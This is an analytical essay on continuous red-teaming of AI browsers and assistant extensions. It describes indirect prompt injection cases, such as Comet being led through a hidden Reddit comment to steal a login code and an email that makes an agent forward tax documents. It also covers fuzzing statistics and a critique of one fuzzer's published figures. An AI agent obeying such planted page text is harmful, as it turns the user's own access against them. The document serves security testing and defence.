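# Continuous automated red-teaming of AI browsers and assistant extensions: how it is done and whether it makes them more resilient

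## AI browsers, planted instructions and repeated testing

An agentic browser is a web browser with a built-in AI model that can read pages and click, type and navigate for the user. Examples include Perplexity's Comet, Google Chrome with Gemini and Microsoft Edge with Copilot. An assistant extension, such as Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, gives an ordinary browser an AI assistant that can read pages and sometimes act on them. Both take in text written by strangers and act with the user's access, so anyone who can put text on a page or in an email can try to make the assistant act against its user's interests.

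Automated red-teaming finds a system's weaknesses by using software to generate, run and score attacks on it. In continuous red-teaming, a team attacks the assistant, fixes what failed and attacks again. It is easier to tell whether this protects against attacks the team has already tried than whether it also protects against attacks nobody has tried yet.

### What the assistant can reach

Assistant extensions such as Claude in Chrome need broad access to the browser. Users who install Claude in Chrome give it permission to read the text of pages, click buttons, type, take screenshots, manage tabs, download files and run scheduled tasks, according to Anthropic's *Get started with Claude in Chrome*. Anthropic also says on its product page, *Claude in Chrome*, that the extension works on sites where the user has already signed in.

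Products differ considerably in what they allow. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven by hand in January and February 2026, including ChatGPT Atlas, which OpenAI has since discontinued. The table gives their results on three points. A frame is a page embedded in another page, as an advertisement often is.

| Product | Reads a frame from another site | Types into a page at the user's request | Types into a page at the page's request |
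|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | No | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | With permission | With permission |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes, in its Auto Browse mode | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |

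The same result in the last column can have different causes. Firefox AI Mode gives its model some page text but no way to act on the page, so no wording could make it type. Gemini, Claude and Comet can type, but their models refused one deliberately simple request. Roesner and Kohlbrenner warn that a more sophisticated attempt might succeed, and for several products they could not tell whether the agent was unable to do something or had only refused.

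### From page text to action

When a user clicks "summarise this page", the browser first collects the page's content. Firefox AI Mode combines the tab's title, the page's text and a request for a concise summary into a prompt, which it displays in the chat window. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Atlas and Claude for Chrome also read elements of the page's code that a human visitor never sees.

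The browser sends all this to the model together with the user's request. The model may return a summary or a command, such as to open an address, click a button or type some words. The browser carries out the command and sends the resulting page back to the model, and the loop continues until the task ends.

When an AI browser collects a page, any instruction planted there enters the same input as the user's request. A language model has no built-in way to treat the request as an instruction and the page text only as information. Developers can label the page text as untrusted or train the model to give it less weight. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre describes such measures as attempts to add a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. It suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a system with authority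 that an outsider can manipulate it into misusing.

In *Agentic Browser Security*, Chaikin and Sahib, who work for the rival browser maker Brave, demonstrated a complete attack on Comet in August 2025. They hid the attack text behind a spoiler tag in a Reddit comment. When the user asked for a summary of the page with a single click, Comet opened the user's Perplexity account page and copied the email address, requested a one-time login code, read that code in the user's open Gmail account, and posted both as a reply to the comment. Researchers from the security firm Zenity have since compromised several current products, according to SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* (2026).

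### Why the wall between websites does not help

Browsers have long used the same-origin policy to contain malicious pages. The policy prevents a page from one origin (roughly, a website as identified by its address) from reading or changing content from another. If a user has a bank's site and an attacker's site open at the same time, the attacker's code cannot read or change the bank's page.

The policy restricts pages, but the agent acts on the user's behalf, so it is allowed to read the bank's site and then type into a different one. In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, the security firm Trail of Bits points out that current agents automatically reuse the user's cookies, the small files by which a site recognises a logged-in user. The firm compares the result to cross-site request forgery, an old attack in which a hostile page makes the browser send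 a request to a site where the user is logged in. Web developers spent years building defences against that attack, but a few sentences of ordinary English can make an agent carry out a similar one.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner got Atlas, in Agent Mode, to leak one site's content to another. The attacker's page embeds a frame from another site and includes text asking that any summary cover the frame's content and be entered into a form on the page. When the user asks for a summary, the agent types it into the form, which submits itself to the attacker. They also made the attack work in reverse, with the embedded frame stealing from the page around it. The reverse attack is more worrying because many sensitive sites now refuse to load inside a frame, while advertisements are embedded in pages of every kind. The researchers conclude that, for an agent with this much access, the same-origin policy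 is only as strong as the agent's resistance to planted instructions.

Browser makers can restore part of the isolation between websites. Trail of Bits proposes that the browser keep a list of every origin whose content has entered the conversation. If the list contained one origin, the agent could send requests only to that origin, and if it contained two or more, the agent could send none. Google's *Chrome Security* describes a looser arrangement for Chrome, which limits the agent to origins relevant to the task and has a separate model, isolated from untrusted content, check its actions.

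Such limits would do little against an attack that begins and ends on a single site. OpenAI gives a hypothetical example in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). A user asks the agent to review unread emails and summarise the main points. One email contains an instruction to forward the user's tax documents to an outside address, and the agent obeys. If the documents are also in the mailbox, everything happens inside the webmail site, so a rule about origins would not block it. Lists of approved sites have a similar gap. Chen, Toyoda and colleagues (2026) observe in *IPI-proxy* that an approved site with a comment field or an editable wiki page will carry an attacker's text as readily as any other site.

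### The vocabulary of testing

The tax-document email is an indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in content an agent reads so that the agent serves the attacker instead of the user. It is indirect because the attacker never types anything to the agent.

An attack technique is the way an injection redirects the agent, regardless of its wording. An email that poses as an urgent note from the user's accountant uses one technique, and an email that poses as a company policy requiring forwarding uses another. Twenty rewrites of the accountant's note still count as one technique.

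To test for this weakness, a team sets up a mailbox with dummy tax documents, plants the email and gives the agent the ordinary request. The team then needs a success detector, the rule or instrument that decides whether an attack worked. The agent's own account of what it did is a poor detector. It is better to check whether the documents arrive in a mailbox that the team controls. Chen and colleagues built the web equivalent, a small separate server that logs any request the planted text causes the agent to send.

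The attack success rate is the share of attacked test runs in which the agent carries out the attacker's task, and it means little without the number of attempts allowed. Suppose the agent forwards the documents in 8 runs out of 100, with one email per run. An attacker who can send ten such emails, each with an independent 8 per cent chance, succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57 per cent. Real attempts are unlikely to be fully independent, but more attempts still raise the attacker's chance of success. Testers also need to measure benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when it is not under attack, because an agent that refuses to open email will never forward a tax document but is useless for email tasks.

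A static attack is written in advance and does not change in response to the target. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises based on the target's responses or designs with knowledge of its defences. Real attackers can adapt, and so can some software, such as fuzzers. A fuzzer generates many test inputs, monitors the target's responses and often uses them to choose the next input. The fuzzer described in *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers* (2025) starts from known injections and has a language model write new variants, using the results of each round to guide the next.

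### The test cycle

A full cycle consists of attack, detection, diagnosis, fix and retest. Diagnosis is the easiest step to skimp on. When the documents arrive in the team's mailbox, the team knows that the defences failed but not where. Perhaps a filter for suspicious content missed the email, the model took the email's text for an order, and the browser sent the message without asking the user to confirm. Each failure needs a different fix: a better filter, adversarial training (retraining a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them), or mandatory user confirmation before anything leaves the mailbox.

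For the retest, the team reruns the attack that worked, along with close variants and a set of ordinary email tasks. The team then adds the attack to its regression set, a collection of attacks that once worked, which it reruns to check that fixes still hold.

Chaikin and Sahib's record of the Comet flaw shows that a fix can pass a test and still be incomplete. They reported the flaw on July 25, 2025, and Perplexity released a first fix two days later. A retest the next day showed that this fix was incomplete. Their final test, on August 13, suggested that Perplexity had fixed the flaw, and they published a week later. Further testing after publication showed that the flaw was still not fully fixed.

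Some teams run this cycle once, some repeat it on a schedule, and some keep searching for new attacks. A single test covers only one version of a product, and these products change quickly. During the few weeks of Roesner and Kohlbrenner's study, Gemini gained the ability to type into pages, and Atlas in its ordinary mode stopped including framed content in its summaries. A scheduled rerun of the regression set catches old faults that an update has brought back, but it can't reveal a new technique because every attack in the set is already known. Only a continuing search, in which people or fuzzers keep devising attacks against the current version, might find one. Vendors and security teams may call either approach continuous testing, but a clean result from a rerun supports a much weaker conclusion than a clean result from a continuing search.

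### Who can fix what

The product's developer can change the model. OpenAI retrains its browser agent on attacks found by its own automated attacker, which can see the agent's internal reasoning. OpenAI does not disclose that reasoning to outsiders. Anthropic says in *Use Claude in Chrome safely* that it trains Claude to refuse malicious instructions and uses separate screening models, called classifiers, to check incoming content and to check each action before it runs.

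An organisation that deploys the product to its staff usually has none of these options. For Claude in Chrome, Anthropic lets administrators turn the extension on or off for everyone and set lists of permitted and forbidden sites. The organisation can also tell staff to approve every action by hand, or to use a browser profile with no sensitive accounts in it. It can still test the product by attacking it. Chen and colleagues designed their toolkit for this situation, and it inserts attack text into pages from approved sites on their way to the agent. But when an attack works because the model followed the planted instructions, the deployer can only restrict what the agent can reach, report the fault and wait for a fix.

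A company that deploys an AI browser also depends on the vendor continuing to support it. In *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, OpenAI gave Atlas users about 30 days' notice that the browser would stop working on August 9, 2026, and pointed them to its desktop app and Chrome extension. A company that had spent months testing Atlas could keep its test attacks, but would have to run them all again on the replacement to learn how well it resisted them.

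### Four claims and the evidence each would need

People who say that continuous red-teaming makes an AI browser safer may mean that testing finds failures, that someone fixes them, that the fixes stop new attack techniques, or that the improvement lasts. Each claim needs different evidence, and it is easy to mistake proof of one for proof of the next.

The easiest claim to support is that red-teaming finds failures. This requires a successful attack that a sound detector confirms and someone else can reproduce. To credit the automated search, a tester would also have to show that it found more failures than a fixed list of old attacks did for the same effort. Neither result shows how many weaknesses remain.

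Testers can check whether a fix worked by running the same attack before and after the change. They need many runs because a model can respond differently to identical input. They should also try reworded versions of the attack and measure how well the assistant still performs legitimate tasks. Comet's record shows the risk of trusting a single retest in which the attack fails.

To measure protection against new techniques, a team needs held-out attacks, which it keeps out of all fixing and training. These must differ from the earlier attacks in technique, not just wording. A developer who has retrained a model on fake notes from accountants learns much more by testing it on a forged company policy than on more fake notes from accountants. The team also has to test the unfixed version on the same attacks, because some of them may never have worked. Attackers who know about the fix and adapt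 to it make the test harder. Anthropic's guidance reports an attack success rate below 0.08 per cent for Claude in Chrome in internal tests that combine "known effective attack techniques", but does not give the number of attempts. This result is evidence about known techniques, and Anthropic cautions that novel attacks may emerge that its evaluations did not cover.

Showing that a product's resistance lasts requires repeating the measurement over months, through model updates and new features, with fresh attacks each time. A low attack success rate on an old set may show only that the product has been tuned to those attacks. OpenAI expects that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and hopes instead to make attacks steadily harder and more expensive. Resilience here means lasting resistance to attacks that nobody used in testing or fixing, with ordinary tasks still completed.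 A product could therefore be resilient even if some attacks succeeded, as long as finding them became increasingly expensive for attackers.

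## Theory: what repeated testing can and cannot establish

The earlier calculation for an attacker who sends ten emails follows a general formula. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A 1 per cent chance per attempt becomes about 63 per cent over 100 attempts.

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
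|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If an attack's success rate falls to a tenth, the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success. This helps a lot if each attempt is expensive or risky, but only a little if the attacker can send emails for free. Anthropic reports a success rate of at most 0.08 per cent for Claude in Chrome. At 0.08 per cent, an attacker making 1,000 independent attempts would have a 55 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, assuming the figure applies to single attempts.

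Systems with the same average attack success rate can also have very different weaknesses. If every email works one time in 100, an attacker who sends the same email 100 times has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If one email in 100 works every time and the rest never work, resending the same email leaves the chance at 1 per cent, and the attacker has to write different ones. A team can only distinguish these cases by running each attack several times.

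### What a clean run rules out

If a team runs 300 independent attacks and none succeeds, the true success rate may still be above zero. At a true rate of 1 per cent, all 300 attacks would fail about 5 per cent of the time, and higher rates would make that even less likely. The team can therefore put a 95 per cent upper confidence bound of about 1 per cent on the success rate. This bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of attacks, so lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000 attacks with no successes.

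Clean tests, in which no attack succeeds, provide less assurance when an attacker can try repeatedly. After 300 clean tests, the team still can't rule out an attack success rate of 1 per cent, and at that rate an attacker with 300 attempts has about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. To show that an attacker with 100 attempts has less than a 5 per cent chance of succeeding, the team would need more than 5,800 clean tests.

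The bound also applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as the tests. Testing 300 forged notes from accountants does not limit how often a forged company policy might succeed. Repeats can also make a sample look larger than it is. If the 300 tests were ten emails sent 30 times each, and success depended mainly on the email, the team would in effect have sampled only ten attacks. The upper bound on the share of such emails that work would then be about 26 per cent.

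Fuzzers that learn from their results break the assumption of independence. The browser fuzzer described earlier uses the results of each round to write the next, so its 250th attempt depends on the 249 before it. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that tests are independent and identically distributed when a fuzzer ignores the program's responses. When feedback guides the search, the chance of finding a vulnerability is supposed to rise as the campaign continues.

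Suppose an adaptive fuzzer succeeds twice in its first 100 attempts and 30 times in its next 100. The average of 16 per cent overstates its early success rate and understates its later one. Many of the later successes may also be near copies of one email that worked, so the 30 successes could amount to a single discovery. A clean run of 300 attempts from an adaptive fuzzer may well be better evidence than one from a fixed list, because the fuzzer had a chance to improve, but the formula doesn't measure how much better.

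Ecologists have a similar problem when they search more intensively around places where they have already found a rare species, and they have statistical corrections for it. *Assurances in Software Testing* calls for similar corrections for fuzzing. Researchers could check these corrections by comparing their predictions with later findings from the same fuzzing campaign.

### Estimating what the fuzzer has missed

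A fuzzer's successes also provide evidence about techniques it has not found yet. Suppose a tester sorts 200 successful attacks by technique and finds six techniques that each appear only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next success will use an unseen technique is 6 divided by 200, or 3 per cent.

This is because six of the 200 successes used a technique that appears in none of the other 199. A success picked at random from the 200 therefore has a 3 per cent chance of using a technique not found among the rest, and the next success should be about as likely to use a new one. The statistician I. J. Good published this estimator in 1953. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), the idea came largely from Alan Turing, who developed it while working to break the Enigma code.

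Marcel Böhme applied the estimator to fuzzing in *STADS* (2018), treating each path through a program as a species that the fuzzer might discover. Twelve hours into one campaign, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs and reached 447 paths exactly once each. The estimated chance that the next input would reach a new path was therefore about 7 in a million. Böhme used this as an upper limit on the chance that the next input would expose a new vulnerability.

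For the AI browser, the 3 per cent is a share of successes, not attempts. If the 200 successes took 10,000 attempts, about 0.06 per cent of further attempts should succeed with an unseen technique. By this rough estimate, if the team completely blocked every technique it had seen, with no side effects, the same fuzzer's success rate would fall from 2 per cent to about 0.06 per cent. An attacker who made 1,000 attempts drawn in the same way would still have about a 45 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

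These figures are less precise than they look. For N independent samples, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guaranteed margin of error of 1/N + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/N), where γ is the accepted chance that the error exceeds this margin. With 200 successes and 95 per cent confidence, the margin is about 36 percentage points, and reducing it to 5 points would take just over 10,000 successes. The actual error will often be much smaller, because the guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution of techniques.

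An adaptive fuzzer biases the estimate of remaining risk downward when it produces many near copies of attacks that worked, because techniques seen only once then make up a smaller share of the total. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Böhme and others which found that existing methods significantly underestimated the risk remaining after feedback-guided fuzzing.

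The estimate also depends on what the tester counts as a separate technique. Counting each impersonated sender as a new technique will produce many singletons, while grouping them all as impersonation may produce none. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applied the same estimator to units of prompts and found that whether discovery levelled off depended on how finely the researchers divided the units, not on the task. A team should therefore decide how to sort techniques before it sees the results.

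A low estimate also does not mean that few techniques remain. The missing 3 per cent could be one technique or hundreds of very rare ones. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) warns that a slowing discovery curve does not mean exhaustion, and gives the example of Shakespeare's vocabulary, for which Efron and Thisted's models were consistent with at least 35,000 words beyond those in his known writings. Even if there were exactly 100 techniques, all equally common, 200 successes would leave about 13 unseen on average.

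All of this assumes that the same fuzzer keeps drawing from the same pool of attacks. A fuzzer that writes only text will never produce an attack hidden in an image, however long it runs. The estimate for that fuzzer could be correct and close to zero even if an attacker using images would succeed on the first try.

### Why new discoveries become expensive

A team whose fuzzer has stopped finding new attacks might try running it on more machines. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied this approach on ordinary software. They ran two popular fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They simulated the extra machines by dividing the recorded times, so a bug found after an hour on one machine counted as found after 30 minutes on two. This assumes that the machines share their findings instantly and without overhead, so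 the results are optimistic.

Each doubling of the number of machines added roughly the same number of new vulnerabilities, so each further vulnerability required exponentially more machines. Adding machines was much more effective for finding the same vulnerabilities faster. In a standard suite of programs with known flaws, 512 simulated machines took less than a minute to find what one machine found in five hours and 40 minutes.

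Suppose a fuzzer finds 20 techniques against an AI browser in a day, and each doubling of computing power adds two more. Finding 10 more techniques in a day would take 32 times the computing power, and finding 20 more would take about 1,000 times. With that thousandfold increase, the fuzzer could find the original 20 in under a minute and a half.

The repeated-attempt formula explains the pattern. If one input in a million triggers a bug, the fuzzer will probably miss it in 10,000 attempts and almost certainly find it in 100 million. Each bug therefore goes from almost never found to almost always found over a fairly narrow range of budgets. When a few bugs are common and a great many are rare, each doubling of the budget makes a few more likely to be found. Böhme and Falk reproduced the pattern in simulations where bug frequencies followed a power law, which is one such distribution. They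 note that the pattern would not hold if every bug were equally easy to find, or if only one remained.

They also assume that the fuzzer stays the same. Security practitioners who commented on the findings noted that a better fuzzer can reduce the testing needed for a discovery by orders of magnitude. The exponential growth in testing therefore deters attackers who search in the same way as the defenders, but is much less of a deterrent to someone with a better method. Attack techniques against AI browsers may also be distributed differently from bugs in the programs that Böhme and Falk tested.

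### What continuous fuzzing has done for ordinary software

Google has continuously fuzzed open-source software since 2016 through a service called OSS-Fuzz. *Raise or Check?* (Kato, Shirai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the service covered 1,320 projects by August 2025. By default, OSS-Fuzz builds each project once a day, fuzzes it and reports any faults to the developers. It also reruns inputs that triggered earlier bugs, much as an AI browser team would rerun its regression set. To narrow down which change introduced a bug, it runs the same input on older versions, halving the range of possible changes each time.

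By 2023, OSS-Fuzz had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities and 36,000 bugs. Developers usually fix them quickly. *An Empirical Study of OSS-Fuzz Bugs* (Ding and Le Goues, 2021) examined 23,907 reports from 316 projects and found a median of 5.3 days from report to confirmed fix, although 22 per cent of the bugs were still unfixed. *What Happens When We Fuzz?* (Keller, Meyers and Meneely, 2023), which began with 44,102 reports, found a median of two days from detection to fix.

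Estimates of how long bugs survive depend on the starting point. Ding and Le Goues found a median of five days to detection, counting from the end of the period in which OSS-Fuzz placed the regression. Keller and colleagues traced bugs back to the change that probably introduced the faulty code and found a median of 324 days from introduction to fix. Of the bugs they could trace, 47 per cent were in the code before the project joined OSS-Fuzz.

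This backlog helps explain why the early sessions find so many bugs. Shirai and colleagues analysed about 1.12 million sessions across 878 projects. The first session found a bug in 36 per cent of projects and the second in 20 per cent. The share fell below 5 per cent by the 26th session, then settled around a median of 2.19 per cent for more than 2,000 further sessions. At that rate, a project running one session a day would find a bug in about eight sessions a year.

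Discoveries were less steady within individual projects. Ding and Le Goues found that many projects had long periods with few discoveries, followed by sudden bursts. A team that stopped testing during a quiet period would have missed the next burst.

Keller and colleagues also checked whether the decline in bug reports lasted once the backlog was gone. Reports declined over time in 94.6 per cent of projects, but in only 51.9 per cent when the researchers excluded bugs that predated the fuzzing. In nearly half the projects, bugs introduced after fuzzing began kept turning up at a steady or rising rate. The projects were growing, which may partly explain this, and the study had no comparison group of similar projects without fuzzing. Still, it provides much stronger evidence that continuous fuzzing finds faults and gets them fixed than that new code becomes safer.

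The bugs that fuzzers find may also differ from those that cause trouble after release. Keller and colleagues looked at 18,794 fuzzer-found bugs in projects with at least one publicly catalogued vulnerability of a known type. Only 9.2 per cent matched the type of a catalogued vulnerability in the same project.

### Where the comparison with software breaks down

Continuous testing of an AI browser might follow a similar pattern, with many flaws found early and fixed quickly, and new ones found only slowly after that. But OSS-Fuzz depends on several features of ordinary software that AI browsers lack.

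Crashes can reveal faults in ordinary programs, and developers can add sanitizers, tools that detect errors such as a program reading memory it should not. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) still describes crash detection as sound but incomplete, because a program can be faulty without crashing. An AI agent that forwards tax documents to an attacker keeps running normally, so the tester has to decide in advance what counts as harm and build a detector for it. A detector that checks only for outgoing emails will miss an injection that makes the agent leave a warning out of its summary. Finding no successful attacks is therefore evidence only about the kinds of harm the detector was built to detect.

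Software fuzzers also measure coverage, which is how much of the program's code the tests have run, and use inputs that reach new code as starting points for further tests. Shirai and colleagues found that coverage rose in 52 per cent of the sessions that found a bug, compared with 21 per cent of those that didn't. Line coverage would be a poor measure of how thoroughly a language model has been tested, because the model runs largely the same code whatever is on the page. Testers can count the techniques, websites or browser functions they have tried, but they have no agreed measure of how much of the agent's behaviour they have explored. When discoveries stop, they therefore can't easily tell whether the product has improved or the fuzzer is stuck.

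Most software bugs occur reliably when a developer reruns the same input. Ding and Le Goues classed 13 per cent of the bugs in their study as flaky, meaning that the test input did not reliably reproduce them. Developers had left 86 per cent of the flaky bugs unfixed, compared with 12 per cent of the others. Flakiness is normal for agents because they often respond differently to the same page. If an attack works in 5 per cent of runs, it will fail in a single retest 95 per cent of the time even if nobody has fixed anything. The team needs 59 reruns without a successful attack to be 95 per cent confident that the rate has fallen below 5 per cent.

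Fixing a model also differs from fixing ordinary software. A programmer can often correct a faulty memory check by changing a few lines, but adversarial training adjusts numerical weights that the model uses for many other tasks. Training on forged accountants' notes could therefore also make the model resist forged company policies, a benefit that a software patch rarely offers. It could also create a new weakness or make the agent refuse legitimate emails. After retraining, a team therefore has to rerun its whole regression set and its ordinary tasks, even if only one attack prompted the change. A rule that requires the user to confirm every outgoing email is closer to an ordinary software fix, and its effects are easier to predict.

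Finally, updates can invalidate much of what the team has learned. Kato and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 77 per cent of the bugs that OSS-Fuzz found came from recent changes, which gives software testers a good idea of where to look. When a vendor replaces the model in an AI browser, the team has no comparable list of changed lines. Any behaviour might be different, so the team has to restart its count of clean tests. If the vendor changed the model every two weeks and the team ran 100 independent tests a day, it could complete 1,400 tests on each version. Even if all were clean, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be about 0.2 per cent per attempt. At that rate, an attacker with 1,000 attempts would have an 88 per cent chance of success.

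## A public browser fuzzer and what its published figures show

Avihay Cohen's Agentic Browser Fuzzer automatically attacks AI browsers and assistant extensions. Cohen released it in October 2025 on BrowserTotal, a free website for testing browser security, and described it in *In-Browser LLM-Guided Fuzzing for Real-Time Prompt Injection Testing in Agentic AI Browsers*. He is co-founder and chief technology officer of Seraphic, the browser-security company that runs BrowserTotal.

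Cohen's search procedure is reasonable, but Seraphic's claims for the fuzzer go beyond what he measured. According to the company's *How To Uncover Prompt Injection Vulnerabilities with In-Browser AI Fuzzer*, AI browsers and extensions block basic attacks, but their failure rates reach 58–74 per cent after ten iterations. Those rates come from a projection. The announcement adds that security teams can run the fuzzer continuously, "drastically improving long-term resilience against novel attacks", but Cohen never measured resilience.

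### One iteration, step by step

Each iteration tests one malicious page on one assistant. The fuzzer has 248 templates in 12 categories, and each template sets out a page's title, visible text, hidden text and a link or button that the assistant should leave alone. One template shows the user a fake security alert, while text elsewhere in the page's code tells the assistant to click a link that the user can't see. Another poses as an email from a compliance team and claims that company policy requires the assistant to open a new tab.

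In about 30 per cent of iterations, the fuzzer explores: it picks a template at random and uses it unchanged. In the other 70 per cent it refines, which means that it picks a template with some preference for those that have worked before and has a language model rewrite it. When refining, the fuzzer picks template i with probability

P(i) = wᵢ·exp(α·sᵢ) / Σⱼ wⱼ·exp(α·sⱼ)

where wᵢ is the template's starting weight, sᵢ is its past success rate and α controls how strongly the fuzzer favours success. Cohen sets α to 2. If all starting weights are equal, a template that has always worked is e², or about 7.4, times as likely to be picked as one that has never worked.

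That is a weak preference in a pool of 248 templates. If one template had always worked and the other 247 never had, the fuzzer would pick the successful one only 2.9 per cent of the time, or about twice in 70 refining iterations. A team that wanted the fuzzer to concentrate on a promising attack would have to raise α considerably.

The language model that rewrites the template also receives the last five attacks, their outcomes and the assistant's replies. If the assistant replied that it couldn't find the button, for example, it probably tried to follow the planted instruction, so the next version only needs to make the button easier to find. The fuzzer saves successful pages for the tester, but the published algorithm does not add them to the templates. After five more attempts, a success affects the search only through the score of its original template.

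The fuzzer then opens the new page in a fresh browser tab, using a blob address so that the browser can load the page from its own memory without an outside web server. It installs monitors to detect a click on the planted link, a form submission or an attempt to open a forbidden address. It then activates the assistant, for example by asking for a summary. The fuzzer waits up to 30 seconds, records the result, closes the tab and begins again.

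Testing in a real browser catches attacks that pasting page text into a chat window would miss. A page can use styling to hide text from people, or add an instruction half a second after loading, when the assistant has already read the page once. However, if the assistant keeps one conversation going across tabs, an instruction from one test may affect the next even when each test opens in a new tab, causing the fuzzer to attribute the result to the wrong attack. Testers should therefore start a new conversation for every test.

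### The cost of 100 iterations

Cohen timed the fuzzer with three language models writing the attacks. Two were Llama models that ran on his own computer, and the third, which he does not name, ran on a remote service.

| Model writing the attacks | Writing the attack | Running the test | Detection | Total | 100 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.3 s | 8.2 s | 0.1 s | 10.6 s | 17.7 min |
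| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.1 s | 8.3 s | 0.1 s | 10.5 s | 17.5 min |
| Unnamed advanced model | 4.7 s | 8.1 s | 0.1 s | 12.9 s | 21.5 min |

At these speeds, it would take 9 to 11 hours to run the 3,000 clean tests needed for an upper bound of about 0.1 per cent. However, that bound assumes the tests are independent, and this fuzzer's attempts are not.

These times are for a simplified test assistant that can do little more than click and scroll. A commercial product may be slower. If every test used the full 30 seconds, 100 iterations with the slowest attack writer would take 58 minutes.

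Running several copies of the fuzzer at once would speed up testing, but Cohen gives inconsistent figures for how much. His scaling formula implies that eight copies would work about seven times as fast as one, while his appendix gives a speed-up of about 3.2 times. His memory estimate also looks too low. He allows 12 GB for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, although his own machine had 96 GB. Even when compressed to four bits per parameter, a common format, the model alone would take up 35 GB.

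A hundred iterations also can't cover all 248 templates. The fuzzer picks among them almost evenly, so it would try only about 80 different ones. Running 248 full iterations takes 43 to 53 minutes, and a simple script could run every template once, unchanged, in less time. A team considering the fuzzer should run that script first, because the fuzzer is worth the extra trouble only if it finds attacks that the fixed list misses.

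### The 58–74 per cent failure rates

The failure rates Seraphic announced come from a table of two AI browsers and four assistant extensions, which Cohen identifies only by letters. He assumes that all six block every simple attack at the start. The table below groups his figures and adds results from a formula he offers to explain them.

| | Iteration 3 | Iteration 5 | Iteration 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
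| Two AI browsers | 0–2% | 19–23% | 58–67% |
| Four assistant extensions | 0–8% | 21–31% | 62–74% |
| Cohen's formula, with full initial defence | 50% | 68% | 90% |

Cohen calls this table "illustrative" and describes its numbers as projected. He also writes that his test agent was "an in-house simulation" and that his results do not reflect the security of any particular product.

The paper is inconsistent about this. Elsewhere Cohen writes that the fuzzer learns to get around the defences of current products within three to five iterations, and that 67 per cent of AI navigation assistants could be manipulated into suggesting an attacker's address. He doesn't say how many assistants there were, and he gives no product names, versions or test logs, so his explicit warnings are a better guide to what he measured than these passing remarks.

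The formula gives the attacker's success rate at iteration i as 1 − D·exp(−0.23i), where D is the share of simple attacks that the product blocks at the start. With D equal to 1, the result at iteration 3 is 1 − exp(−0.69), or about 50 per cent, but no product in the table is above 8 per cent at that iteration. The gap is smaller at iteration 10, where the formula gives 90 per cent, but this is still well above the highest figure in the table. Cohen says he derived the 0.23 empirically, but it doesn't fit the only figures he gives for comparison.

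The table's figures for an unprotected assistant have a different problem, which is an early drop in the attack success rate. The assistant blocks 35 per cent of simple attacks, so 65 per cent succeed at the start. The success rate falls to 42 per cent by iteration 3, then rises to 58 and later 89 per cent. The drop is a problem because an attacker who learns from each attempt should not do worse than one who keeps sending the original attacks.

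The meaning of a success rate "at iteration 10" is also unclear. In Cohen's algorithm an iteration is a single attack, which either works or fails, so a percentage requires many separate campaigns. He doesn't say how many. If 70 per cent meant the share of campaigns that succeeded at least once in ten attempts, the rate per attempt would be only about 11 per cent. Readers of Seraphic's announcement would probably assume that the tenth attack works 70 per cent of the time, which would be a much worse failure.

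Cohen's projection assumes that current products rely mainly on lists of suspicious keywords and similar simple rules. A language model could plausibly soon find wording that such rules don't cover. But Anthropic and OpenAI both describe training their models to resist planted instructions, and Anthropic also uses classifiers. Outside researchers have broken products with these defenses too, but their measurements can't confirm or refute Cohen's projected curve.

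### The 73 and 71 per cent feature figures

Seraphic also reports attack success rates of 73 per cent for page summaries and 71 per cent for answering questions about a page. The body of Cohen's paper contains no measurements that support either figure. It rates the risk of seven browser features in words, based on how much page content each one reads and how much damage an attack could do. Summaries and question answering are both rated "very high". The number 71 does appear in the table of projections, but as the tenth-iteration figure for one of the unnamed extensions.

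The ratings are sensible. To summarise a page, an assistant has to read most of it, and users may trust the summary more than they would trust the page. This is a good reason to test summaries early, but it isn't evidence of how often an attack on them would succeed.

### Do stronger models write better attacks?

Cohen also compares how well the three language models write attacks. In 100 iterations each, Llama 3.1 produced 5 successful attacks, Llama 3.3 produced 8 and the advanced model produced 15. He calls these figures illustrative as well, and the target was his simplified assistant. They are weak evidence that a better language model writes more persuasive attacks, though the idea is plausible.

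Cohen suggests testing the difference with a chi-square test, which measures how far results depart from what chance alone would produce. He gives a value of 8.47, which would be statistically significant. His own formula gives a lower value. If the models were equally good, each would be expected to have 28/3, or about 9.33, of the 28 successes, so

χ² = [(5 − 9.33)² + (8 − 9.33)² + (15 − 9.33)²] / 9.33 ≈ 5.6

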